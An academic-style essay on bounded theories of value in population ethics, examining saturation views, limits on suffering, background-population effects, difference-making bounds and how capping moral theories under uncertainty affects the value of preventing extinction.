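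A defender can point out that this requires good and bad to match to about one part in 10¹⁷, and nobody will ever know that they do. If the balance could fall anywhere within a range of millions of units, one more good solar system barely changes the chance that the balance is positive, so expected value does not jump. But under the same uncertainty, maximising expected value means maximising the chance that good comes out ahead, almost regardless of how far ahead. This is because a world that large has a value close to 1 if good exceeds bad by any sizeable margin, and close to −1 if bad exceeds good by such a margin.

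Ng's rule also subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, because it uses average welfare, but it avoids the tipping. In the two million galaxies, one flourishing solar system barely raises the average. With the limit of 14.4 billion average lives from the earlier example, it adds less than a ten-millionth of the value of one good life. The rule has a different problem when the average is below zero and the population is large, because adding more people who suffer at the same level then adds almost no badness.

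### Suffering that costs almost nothing

In Forethought's draft, MacAskill gives three options for the Saturation View. The badness of suffering could add up without limit, saturate at a limit equal in size to the limit on good, or saturate at a larger one. He has some sympathy for saturation, because a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture seems worse to him than a hell full of copies of its worst-off inhabitant. He admits that this intuition is less clear than the corresponding one about happy lives. A larger limit on badness implies that no population of good lives could outweigh a sufficiently large and diverse population of suffering lives, and he is not sure whether this is a defect.

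Under either kind of limit, extra suffering eventually lowers a world's value by almost nothing. With the toy function, if a world already contains a million units of one type of pain, any amount of further pain of that type lowers its value by less than one millionth. Two millionths of a unit of a new kind of joy would more than make up for it. Adding any number of new victims, along with one person whose life is barely good, would then make the world better, even though the pain is as bad for each new victim as it was for the first.

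MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem. In his April 2026 draft, he describes the difficulty of handling very bad worlds as "the strongest argument against Saturationism". He replies that every view with a lower limit has a similar flaw when combined with expected value. Suppose someone thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. They can do nothing, or take an action that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is not. If the existing suffering is close enough to the lower limit, the trillion extra lives subtract less value than the one life adds, so expected value favours the action.

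This reply is correct, and it also applies to joint aggregation and bounded utility. With the toy function, a world with a net balance of −1,000 has a value of −0.999. A gamble with a 1 percent chance of cancelling all its suffering and a 99 percent chance of adding any amount of suffering, however large, has an expected value of at least −0.99, so it counts as an improvement. Switching to a different bounded view therefore doesn't avoid the problem. But the reply gives no reason to accept that added suffering matters so little, and Parfit would presumably have taken it as an argument against lower limits in general.

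MacAskill suggests setting the lower limit so far down that the problem arises only in worlds with astronomical numbers of near-identical sufferers, where intuitions may be unreliable. But a tiny chance of getting near that limit would then dominate almost any decision, which is also the drawback of a very high upper limit.

### Suffering without a limit

Removing the lower limit respects Parfit's judgement about the two hells, and Moorhouse and MacAskill consider separate aggregation without any meaningful lower limit perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view. But removing the limit also brings back a one-sided fanaticism. Because the value of good outcomes is still capped, even a tiny chance of a bad enough outcome outweighs any good outcome.

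In MacAskill's example, one option is a billion galaxies of suffering for certain. The other is a billion billion galaxies of bliss for certain, plus a tiny chance of N lives that are just barely worse than nothing. That chance is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in digits. If badness adds up without limit and goodness does not, the galaxies of suffering are the better option when N is large enough. A totalist can offset a remote chance of suffering with an equally remote chance of bliss, but here the value of bliss is capped, so it cannot offset suffering on a large enough scale.

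An upper limit alone is also hard to defend from the axioms of rational choice, because the St Petersburg argument works equally well with harms in place of prizes. Someone who accepts Continuity and the dominance principles for gambles with infinitely many outcomes needs a lower limit for the same reason that they need an upper one. They then have to accept that additional suffering makes almost no difference to the value of a population that already contains enough of it.

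### What this does to the value of survival

A limit on the value of good futures is meant to moderate the case for preventing extinction, but without a matching limit on bad futures, it can reverse that case. Suppose that extinction has a value of zero and that, if humanity survives, there is a 99 percent chance of 10¹⁴ good lives and a 1 percent chance of 10¹⁴ terrible ones, each as bad as a good life is good. The table gives the expected value of survival and of reducing extinction risk by one percentage point without changing those chances.

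| Rule | Value of survival, in billions of lives | Value of the cut in risk, in billions of lives |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 98,000 | 980 |
| Good and bad each capped at 100 billion | 98 | 0.98 |
| Good capped at 100 billion, bad at 1 trillion | 89 | 0.89 |
| Good capped at 100 billion, bad at 10 trillion | −1 | −0.01 |
| Good capped at 100 billion, bad unlimited | −901 | −9.0 |

In the last row, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is as bad as losing nine billion good lives. It would also save an expected 80 million people alive now, but that is far too few to change the result. With these numbers, survival is worse than extinction whenever the chance of a terrible future exceeds about 0.1 percent.

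These figures subtract the bad from the good within each future. If good and bad lives are instead totaled separately and only the good total is capped, survival can have negative value even with no risk of a terrible future. With a cap of 100 billion good lives, a future of 10¹⁴ people is worse than extinction if more than one life in a thousand is as bad as a good life is good.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar result for joint aggregation with an upper limit only. In their example, the best feasible future has a value of 1, a flourishing society confined to our solar system 0.8, and the worst feasible future −10,000. If survival would otherwise lead to the flourishing society, extinction is preferable once the chance of the worst future exceeds about one in 12,500. They find it strange that the bounded view on which near-best futures are easiest to reach is also unusually likely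 to favour extinction.

Ranking extinction above survival does not imply that anyone may cause extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a theory can assign values to outcomes without always recommending the best one, and most people think there are strong reasons against killing everyone that do not depend on how the future would go. But the ranking removes the usual argument for making sacrifices to lower extinction risk, and replaces it with an argument for preventing terrible futures, even when doing so does not change the chance of extinction.

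A lower limit can restore the positive value of survival if it is shallow enough. If the worst possible future is L times as bad as the best is good, and survival leads to one or the other, survival is worth having only when the chance of the worst is below 1/(L + 1). That threshold is one half when the limits are equal, one in eleven when the lower limit is ten times as deep, and one in 10,001 when it is 10,000 times as deep. The axioms that require a lower limit do not determine L. With a smaller L, additional suffering starts to count for little sooner, while with a larger L, even a small chance of a terrible future can make survival not worth having.

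## Where the limit lies in a large universe

The limits discussed so far apply to whole outcomes, which include past people and people living elsewhere. How much a new life adds therefore depends on people whom no choice can affect. Suppose that under Ng's rule ten billion lives reach half the limit, and that a billion more people will live at average welfare. If only the eight billion people alive today counted, the newcomers would add as much value as about 555 million lives at full weight. Including the 120 billion people of the past reduces that figure to about 135,000. If archaeologists then discovered that another 20 billion people had lived in prehistory, it would fall to about 34,000.

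Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection, and Hudson's hermit case is an instance of it. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces the objection to McMahan's *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), which raised it against the average view, and credits Parfit with the example of the ancient Egyptians.

*Sum of Averages* tries to save the average view by grouping lives according to when they start, so that people born in the distant past no longer affect the value of a birth today. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* replies that slightly modified versions of the objection are similarly strong. The value of a birth today could still depend on who was born at the same time on a planet we will never reach. The simplest way to avoid all such cases is to make the value of each life independent of everyone else's.

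### Separability

A view is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Formally, adding the same group of people to two populations does not change which is better. The total view satisfies this condition. So do critical-level views, which subtract a fixed amount c from each person's welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off in absolute terms. Each gives every life a number that depends only on that life, and then adds the numbers.

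The average view and the rules of Hurka, Ng, and Asheim and Zuber violate separability. Sider's geometrism does too, because how much a good life adds depends on how many people are better off. On the Saturation View, a distant civilisation whose experiences resemble ours would reduce the value of ours. Bounded utility is separable when outcomes involve no risk, because it ranks them by total welfare, but with most bounded curves its ranking of gambles depends on how much welfare exists elsewhere.

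If each good life adds a fixed amount of value whatever else exists, enough good lives will exceed any limit. Any view that limits the value of numbers must therefore let the value a good life adds sometimes depend on what else exists.

### How a large background undoes the limit

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) study how views rank options as the background population grows. This population consists of the people who will exist at the same welfare levels whatever we choose. Because a long past uses up much of the available value, one might expect the dependence on other people to strengthen the case for attending to the present, but Tarsney and Thomas prove nearly the opposite.

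The average view shows how the result works. Let Z be the number of beings in the background and c their average welfare. Adding a group of X people with average welfare x changes the overall average by

X(x − c) / (X + Z).

When Z is far larger than any group we could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the numerator determines the ranking. The numerator is the value that a critical-level view with level c assigns to the group. So if that critical-level view ranks one option above another, the average view does too once the background is large enough. A second theorem extends this to variable value views, because their population factor has levelled off by then and only the average still changes. Both theorems also cover how much better one option is than another, so Tarsney and Thomas can apply them to gambles.

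Tarsney and Thomas begin with ten billion people at a welfare of 1. We can either raise them to 2 or leave them as they are and create many new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, then on the average view it is better to help the ten billion, however many people we could create. This can change if there is also a background population whose lives are neutral on average. By their formula, 3.4 billion such lives are enough to make creating a trillion new people the better option, because the neutral lives lower the average of the small population much more than that of the large one.

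The theorems also imply that Ng's rule leads to a version of the conclusion it was designed to avoid. Suppose the background population consists of ten trillion neutral lives. Under Ng's rule, it is then better to add 1.11 trillion people at a welfare of 1 than ten billion people at a welfare of 100. That is only about 11 percent more people than the total view requires.

### How large the background is

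Tarsney and Thomas base their minimum on the Earth's past. They assume that at least 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. That makes 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. Counting all vertebrates over the last 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰.

If a mouse counts for a fiftieth of a person, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests, the estimate falls only to about 10¹⁶. Weighting animals by both lifespan and the number of neurons in the cortex lowers it to 10¹³, still a thousand times the present human population. Even without animals, the background of past humans is more than ten times as large as the present population.

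The evidence about populations beyond the Earth is much weaker. The universe appears to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99 percent of them are out of reach, and together their populations would be far larger than any future population of ours. But nobody has evidence of even one such civilisation, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this claim than in the claim about mammals.

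To see how these numbers affect the value of reducing extinction risk, they assume ten billion present people at a welfare of 1, a possible future of 10¹⁷ people at 2, a background population whose welfare averages 0, and a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe that prevents that future. They then ask how much present welfare it would be worth giving up, on the average view, for a small cut in that risk. The last column applies their exchange rate to a cut of one in a hundred million.

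| View and background | Welfare per present person worth giving up, per unit of probability | Share of present welfare worth giving up for a cut of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Average view, no background | 2 | 0.000002% |
| Average view, 10¹³ beings | 4,000 | 0.004% |
| Average view, 10²⁰ beings | 20 million | 20% |
| Total view, any background | 20 million | 20% |

With no background population, the size of the future hardly matters. With a background of 10¹³ beings, the stakes grow in proportion to the background, and with 10²⁰ they grow in proportion to the future population, as on the total view. In the rows with a background, the figures are the same for Ng's rule with a limit of 14.4 billion average lives. This is because 10¹³ beings bring the rule's population factor to its limit, and the rule then ranks outcomes as the average view does.

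### Where the result stops

The average view reaches full agreement with a critical-level view only if the background population is large relative to the population at stake. 10²⁰ animals far outnumber a future of 10¹⁷ people, but are far fewer than the 10⁵² lives that Bostrom thinks an interstellar civilisation could support. With a future that large, full agreement would require vast numbers of aliens. With the Earth's animals alone, the average view would stay in the middle regime, where extinction risk still matters enormously.

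The average welfare of the background also decides whether survival is good. Tarsney and Thomas think that wild animals, most of which die young, probably average close to zero and perhaps slightly below it. A background of advanced civilisations could average almost anything. If it averaged 3, each future person with a welfare of 2 would count as a loss of one unit, and the average view would treat our survival as a disaster that grows in proportion to the number of future people. Anyone who holds such a view would have to estimate the welfare of beings nobody will ever observe.

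Other agents could exploit this. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view and everyone in Andromeda accepts the total view. The Andromedans could create astronomical numbers of small creatures with nearly neutral lives and send us proof, and we would then have to act much as totalists do.

Asheim and Zuber's rank discounting does not converge with the additive views, but it has even stranger implications. With β at 0.9 and at least 86 people already living at 100, adding two people at 99 is better than adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 gets so little weight that the other person's one-unit shortfall counts for more. Tarsney and Thomas also derive what they call the Snobbish Conclusion. If enough people already have lives slightly better than some excellent life, adding one such excellent life can make things so much worse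 that no number of even better lives would compensate.

### A limit on total welfare

These theorems concern averages and ranks. Bounded utility depends on total welfare, and a similar result holds for some curves but not others. Suppose total welfare T has value v(T) = T/(T + B), so that a total of B is worth half the limit. Our civilisation could produce either B or 10B, and the welfare in the rest of the universe is the same either way. The table shows how many times as much value the larger future adds as the smaller one.

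| Total welfare elsewhere | v(T) = T/(T + B) | v(T) = 1 − e^(−T/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.58 |
| 10B | 5.7 | 1.58 |
| 100B | 9.2 | 1.58 |
| 1,000B | 9.9 | 1.58 |

If there is nothing elsewhere, the first function limits the value of larger futures, and a future ten times as large is worth less than twice as much. If there is 1,000B elsewhere, the larger future is worth almost ten times as much, close to the result on the total view. The function is still bounded, but our choices move the total along a nearly straight part of the curve.

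Moorhouse and MacAskill generalise from cases like this and treat any universe-wide bound as linear for practical purposes, because the difference we can make to the whole universe is tiny and a smooth concave function is close to a straight line over a short enough stretch. The last column shows that this is too general. The function is close to linear for us only if our contribution is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends. With the exponential function, that distance is the same everywhere, so each additional B of welfare reduces the slope by 63 percent, whether the universe already holds nothing or 1,000B.

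A defender of bounds could therefore choose the exponential. Apart from changes of scale, it is the only kind of curve with an upper limit on which the ranking of gambles never depends on a fixed background. But it has no lower limit. At a total of −10B its value is already about −22,000, which brings back the one-sided fanaticism about suffering. Mirroring the curve would give bad totals a limit too, but if the total without us is −1,000B, a future of 10B would then be worth about 12,800 times as much as a future of B, compared with 10 times on the total view.

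The exponential also makes everything we do almost worthless in absolute terms. With welfare of 1,000B elsewhere, it multiplies the value of both futures by about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. Their ratio is unchanged, but anything the person cares about apart from total welfare, such as keeping a promise, would outweigh the survival of humanity. With a cap that the rest of the universe has already reached, additional welfare has no value at all.

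Ng's geometric formula has the same exponential shape, but the exception does not apply to it. Under his rule, adding a group changes both the population factor and the average. As the background population grows, the change in the population factor shrinks exponentially, while the change in the average shrinks only in inverse proportion to the background's size. The change in the average, which is linear, therefore soon dominates.

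For functions of total welfare, the number of background beings matters only through their combined welfare. Adding 10²⁰ fish with perfectly neutral lives would not shift the curve. But 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates whose lives averaged one millionth of a good human life would add the equivalent of 5 × 10¹⁴ good human lives, more than 60,000 times the present population, and an average of minus one millionth would subtract as much. No one can estimate average animal welfare to anywhere near one millionth of a good human life.

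### Bounding only the difference we make

All these difficulties arise because the bound covers beings our choices don't affect. One could exclude them and rank options by the average or total welfare of those who live from now on. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the attractive idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and that it brings people who share the same values into conflict.

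In their example, which goes back to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, Ann chooses now and Ben chooses a century later. Each wants the highest average welfare among those who live after their own choice. Ann can create one person at a welfare of 0 who lives before Ben's choice, or one at −1 who lives after it. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the earlier person, Ben doesn't count that life and creates the one person at 6. If she creates the later one, he creates three people at 5 to reduce that life's effect on the average. Ann foresees that the average after her choice will be 3 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so she creates the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three people at 5.

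Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a related option, which they call a difference-making view. The bound applies to the difference between the universe with and without our contribution, so the number of distant galaxies with happy inhabitants has no effect. With v(T) = T/(T + B), a future of 10B is again worth 1.8 times a future of B. They add that the bound will matter little in practice unless it is also low enough for a civilisation to get close to it.

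In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a difference to how good it is. In a talk of the same title, Greaves accepts that it makes sense to concentrate on what one can control. But Greaves and colleagues show that combining the desire to make a difference with risk aversion, which a bound on the difference introduces, violates stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some level.

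A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a coin toss has settled whether the rest of the universe contains no welfare or one unit. The steady policy adds one unit either way. The conditional policy adds 2.1 units if the rest of the universe contains no welfare, and nothing otherwise.

| Policy | Total if the rest is empty | Total if the rest holds one unit | Expected value of the difference we make, with v(d) = d/(d + 1) |
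|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 2.1 | 1 | 0.34 |

The steady policy gives an even chance of a universe with one unit or two, and the conditional policy gives an even chance of one unit or 2.1. Anyone who cares about how good the universe turns out to be should choose the conditional policy. Bounding the difference a policy makes favours the steady policy by a wide margin, because it gives heavy weight to the chance of adding nothing, even though the universe is already well off in that case.

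Greaves and colleagues also find that people who reason this way can collectively defeat their own aims. Suppose a thousand civilisations can each create one unit of welfare for certain or take an independent 60 percent chance of creating three. With the same function, the sure unit is worth 0.50 and the gamble 0.45, so each civilisation takes the sure unit and together they create 1,000 units. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have created more than 1,600.

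It is also unclear whose difference the bound should apply to. Ten choices that add one unit each are worth 5 in total if the bound applies to each choice, and 0.91 if it applies to their sum. Applying the bound to a civilisation's whole difference avoids this problem, but the idea of making a difference gives no reason to choose a civilisation over a person, a government or a species.

Someone could accept these results and say that the bound expresses a special concern for our own civilisation, not a judgement about how good the universe is. This concern would be much like the partiality Ng allowed people when their own interests are at stake. The position is coherent and escapes the objection from dominance, but anyone who takes it can no longer claim that a larger future adds little to the goodness of the world.

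### Common-sense utopia as a measure of height

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a test case for how high to set a difference-making bound. In what they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, but society never spreads outside our solar system. People are very happy, have ample resources, and are free to do almost anything that harms no one, and nature has recovered. On the total view, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future across the reachable galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guarantee of this utopia.

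MacAskill finds such trades very hard to accept. In a 2025 online discussion, he considered a version with about 10²² reachable stars, in which a civilisation spread over all of them could be more than 10²² times as large as a solar-system utopia. The total view would then prefer a one-in-10²² chance of that civilisation to the solar-system utopia for certain. He would also refuse a 10 percent chance of a utopia 20 times the size. He thinks that anyone who adopts an upper bound does so because of judgements like these, and that the value of a solar-system utopia would therefore be more than halfway to the bound.

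If the utopia is worth exactly half the limit, no gamble that risks extinction can beat it unless the chance of success is above one half. With v(T) = T/(T + B), a total twenty times the utopia's is worth 0.95 of the limit, so the gamble needs a 52.5 percent chance of success. This rules out the trades that troubled MacAskill. It also rules out taking a 50 percent chance of filling billions of galaxies with flourishing lives, though taking that chance is not obviously a mistake.

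The longer the utopia lasts, the less such a bound limits the weight of the future. MacAskill's version continues until the Sun's red giant phase ends, in about five billion years. With lives of a hundred years, it contains 5 × 10¹⁸ people, about 600 million times the number alive now. If B is set at that number of lives, the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives has 99.998 percent of its total-view value. If the same judgement applied to a utopia lasting a single century, B would be only 10¹¹ lives, and the 10¹⁴ lives would have about a tenth of one percent of their total-view value. MacAskill accepts that a bound only slightly weakens the case for giving priority to the long-term future.

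The judgement about the utopia in MacAskill's example also compares two very large futures, so it does not settle how the utopia compares with the eight billion people alive today. A curve that fits this judgement can bend sharply before it reaches the utopia or stay straight until close to it. Anyone who wants the bound to protect present people therefore needs a further judgement that compares them with the utopia.

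The appeal to common sense also gives no independent support for the height of the bound, because it consists of the same reluctance to gamble that motivates having a bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves argue that people are poor judges of scale and tend to see a future just out of reach as almost ideal. If a solar system seems large enough to us, that may be because it is the largest place most people can picture.

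### Physical limits on value

Physics might provide a height for the cap that does not depend on intuition. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value, unless current physics is wrong in fundamental ways. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, we could never reach galaxies more than about 14.5 billion light-years away, even at the speed of light. Matter eventually decays, which limits the time available. A finite region can also store only a finite amount of information. By one standard bound, the whole reachable universe can store at most about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits.

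The argument starts with economic growth. At 2 percent a year, the world economy would grow by a factor of 10⁸⁶⁰ in 100,000 years, roughly the time it would take to settle the Milky Way. Even turning the galaxy's entire mass into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, each producing a million dollars' worth of goods a year, would imply growth of only 0.08 percent a year over that period. No civilisation can expand faster than light, so the matter it controls grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate.

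The argument about value in general applies to people who claim that some things are infinitely more valuable than others. Suppose someone prefers one banana to any number of blueberries. If the galaxy's mass would make at most 3 × 10⁴⁵ blueberries, valuing a banana at slightly more than that many blueberries leads to the same decision in every choice the person could face, without infinite value.

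This bound limits what can exist without changing the value of each life. A totalist can accept the whole argument and still count the last possible life as much as the first, so value rises linearly with population until matter runs out. Even the galaxy's 4 × 10⁴⁰ possible people would be 5 × 10³⁰ times the present population, so on this view a minute chance of creating them would still outweigh everyone alive now. Sandberg and Manheim also conclude that the limit is very high, writing that physical limits imply possible value "far beyond that which humans currently imagine".

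If the physics is right, a physical limit does rule out the St Petersburg game, because no one could pay its larger prizes, and with it the choice between infinite payoffs. Sandberg and Manheim concede that any chance that the physics is wrong brings infinite expected value back, but they reply that a rational person should ignore an event too improbable for any possible evidence to establish. The strongest evidence they allow for has odds of about e^(10¹²³) to 1, so their rule excludes only probabilities below about 1 in e^(10¹²³), and a one-in-10³⁰ chance of settling the galaxy keeps its full weight.

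## Capping how much each moral theory can count

The bounds discussed so far belong to particular views about value or gambles, and nobody can be sure that any of those views is correct. Even someone who finds a bounded view convincing should have some credence in the total view, and that credence can be enough for the total view to decide the choice, as it can for someone who favours the person-affecting view. One response is to limit how much any single theory can count in a decision, whatever it implies about value.

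### How a small credence settles the choice

The problem comes from the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, where an option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a theory. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Calvin Baker, 2024) shows the rule's appeal with the example of an agent who can lie to avoid a slightly awkward moment. She has a credence of two thirds in classical utilitarianism, on which lying is worth 2 and telling the truth 1, and one third in Kantian ethics, on which lying is worth −100 and telling the truth 10. Telling the truth has an expected choiceworthiness of 4 and lying −32, so under this rule she should tell the truth, even though she thinks that lying is probably right.

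The same sensitivity to stakes lets an unbounded theory decide questions about the future. Let S, the present stake, be the welfare that people alive now would gain if advanced AI succeeds. A theory's future ratio, k, is the value it assigns to all future people divided by S. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in a bounded theory with a k of 10 and 1 percent confident in an unbounded theory with a k of 10²⁰. If a gain of S to people alive now counts equally on both, the effective ratio is

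0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10²⁰ = 9.9 + 10¹⁸.

The bounded theory contributes 9.9 to this sum. If its k were 0 or 1,000 instead of 10, the result would change by less than one part in 10¹⁵, so the position of the bound makes no practical difference for this person. To bring the effective ratio down to 20, their credence in the unbounded theory would have to be about one in 10¹⁹.

*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) shows that this pattern is general. In a choice that affects the chance of extinction, the difference in value between the options on the total view grows without limit as the possible future population grows. The average view, Hurka's variable value views and person-affecting views can favor the other option only by a bounded amount. If the population is large enough, the total view therefore determines the choice at any credence above zero.

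The populations need not be astronomical. In one example, humanity can expect another million years with seven billion people per century, and the present generation can give up 0.1 percent of its lifetime welfare to cut the chance of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence of about 1 percent in the total view is enough to support the sacrifice. In another, present people give up a tenth of their quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets, and a credence of one in 100 million is enough.

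Variable value views stay close to the total view for small populations and to the average view for large ones. Moral uncertainty can reverse this pattern. Suppose someone is unsure whether the total or the average view is true and could add one person whose life is good but below average. The larger the existing population, the less the addition lowers the average, while its value on the total view stays the same. The person choosing therefore sides with the total view when the population is large and is more likely to side with the average view when it is small.

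Critical-level views can also dominate, because their stakes, like those of the total view, grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that a 40 percent credence in the total view and a 10 percent credence in a view with critical level c are together equivalent to a 50 percent credence in a view with critical level c/5. If future lives fell below c/5, the calculation would favour extinction, and more strongly the more people there could be.

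### Whether this is a mistake

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this effect swamping and think it is correct. They compare it to the first atomic test. Before the test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that hypothesis would have dominated any decision about the test, however unlikely it seemed. It would have been absurd to respond by counting the destruction of the planet as less bad than it would be. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that a moral theory with more at stake should likewise have more weight.

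The comparison is a good reason not to dismiss the total view, but everyone agreed on how bad a burning atmosphere would be compared with postponing a test, and there is no such agreed scale between moral theories. Greaves and Ord compare four people at a welfare of 50 with sixteen people at 25. The smaller population is better by 25 on the average view, and the larger is better by 200 on the total view. With equal credence in each view, the larger population is better in expectation. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million makes the smaller population better in expectation, without changing which outcomes the average view implies are better, or by what proportion. The usual solution, which the calculation of 10¹⁸ relied on, is to assume that two theories agree on the value of a given benefit to someone who already exists.

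That solution does not exclude theories with the same structure and higher stakes. Suppose someone who used to care more about her family than about strangers comes to value everyone equally. As MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out, she may now value strangers as much as she used to value her family, or value her family only as much as she used to value strangers. She ranks all options the same way in both cases, but she thinks more is at stake in the first. They call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other.

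The total view need not dominate the calculation once amplified theories are allowed. A credence of one in a million in a person-affecting theory on which everything matters 10³⁰ times as much as usual would contribute 10²⁴, a million times as much as the total view did. Greaves and Ord suggest giving such "hysterical" theories very low credence. Baker replies that a theory and its amplified versions have the same implications and offer the same explanations, so only raw intuition can tell them apart. Whether the calculation favours present or future people would then depend on tiny credences in theories that hardly anyone has considered. This is a reason for some kind of cap even for someone who is not trying to protect people alive now.

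Ignoring very small probabilities would not be enough. Greaves and Ord agree that a minute credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not govern anyone's behaviour. But they think a credence in the total view is more like the chance of a house fire, which people insure against even though it is well under 1 percent. They say that, given the state of the debate, an honest inquirer's credence in the total view or a critical-level view should probably be at least 1 percent.

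Greaves and Ord are more worried by the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose someone accepts a variable value view because it avoids that conclusion, but has some credence, however low, in the total view and none in other critical-level views. Then, for any population of excellent lives, maximising expected choiceworthiness favours a large enough population of barely good ones. They accept that this may be a reason to modify the rule, but think the modification should apply only to extreme cases. A cap that changes the result at a credence of 1 percent goes much further than they suggest.

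### Clipping and scaling

A cap can either clip or scale a theory's values. Clipping ignores all value above a fixed level. Scaling multiplies every value by the same small number, so that the range from the theory's worst to its best outcome shrinks to a fixed size. The table applies each method, with a limit of 100 units of S, to an unbounded theory. Extinction is the worst outcome here, and the entries leave out the value of the gain to present people.

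| Outcome | Unbounded theory | Clipped at 100 | Scaled to a range of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A flourishing society in one solar system | 10⁶ | 100 | 10⁻¹² |
| A flourishing society across many galaxies | 10²⁰ | 100 | 100 |

With either method, at a credence of 1 percent, the theory now adds at most one unit of S to the value of survival. With clipping, the solar system and the galaxies are equally good, so the solar system for certain is better than a 99 percent chance of the galaxies. With scaling, any chance of the galaxies above one in 10¹⁴ is still better than the solar system for certain, as it was before scaling. Scaling reduces the weight of a fanatical theory but leaves the theory just as fanatical, so it doesn't change the choices of someone who is certain that the theory is true.

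Clipping has the drawbacks of any low cap, including a new way of favouring long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that the past was also wonderful but cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good. Another would benefit a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. If a good past has already brought the world to the cap, benefiting everyone adds no value, so a clipped theory favours the second policy, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

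Scaling distorts everyday choices because the multiplier that shrinks 10²⁰ to 100 also shrinks every other value in the theory. Suppose someone is 99 percent confident in the total view and 1 percent confident in a theory that forbids some kind of medical research. The research would give people alive now a benefit worth 0.01 S and would not affect the future. After scaling, the benefit counts for 10⁻²⁰ S on the total view. The other theory's range is small enough to need no scaling. If the prohibition counts for even a millionth of S on that theory, it outweighs the benefit by a factor of about a trillion after weighting by credence. The theory with 1 percent credence again settles the choice, this time because the more probable theory has a larger range and is scaled down.

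Moorhouse and MacAskill also object that scaling by the best achievable future makes a theory's weight depend on how much of the universe people could ever reach. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that this region was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who scaled in this way would have cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of what it had been, even for choices whose effects they already knew. If the best future were worth 10²⁹ instead of 10²⁰, the solar-system society's value in the table would fall from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²¹. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that discovering a larger universe should make the unbounded view irrelevant to decisions.

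A footnote to the Forethought essay gives one way to resist this. Before knowing what the world is like, supporters of an unbounded view would want most of their influence in possible worlds where people can create more value than anyone could in ours, perhaps infinitely more. They would then have very little influence here. But this reasoning would give the total view almost no influence in any finite universe, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a hypothetical bargain. Clipping at a fixed multiple of S avoids the objection more simply, because the clipping level does not depend on the best achievable future.

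One could also scale each theory by its range over the options available in each decision, so that distant galaxies matter only when a choice affects them. The same essay warns that this can produce cycles. With only two options, every theory has the same range after scaling, so the choice becomes a vote weighted by credence. Suppose someone has equal credence in three theories, which rank options A, B and C as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A.

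### Three theories and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill use three kinds of utilitarianism, each held with a credence of one third, to illustrate how much depends on the method of comparison. One has no limits on value, one has both an upper and a lower limit, and one has only an upper limit. The table gives the value of four outcomes on each theory, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. The last two columns give the probabilities of these outcomes under a safety-focused option and an upside-focused option.

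| Outcome | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

The next table gives the average value of each option, with the theories set to agree on something different in each row. Variance normalisation gives every theory the same spread of values over a fixed probability distribution of outcomes, and its row shows the result Moorhouse and MacAskill report. The other rows follow from the values above, assuming the dystopia in their upside-focused option is as bad as the worst feasible future. Extinction is worth 0 in every row, but the units differ between rows.

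| What the theories agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside |
| Spread of values (variance) | similar | similar | Safety, narrowly |
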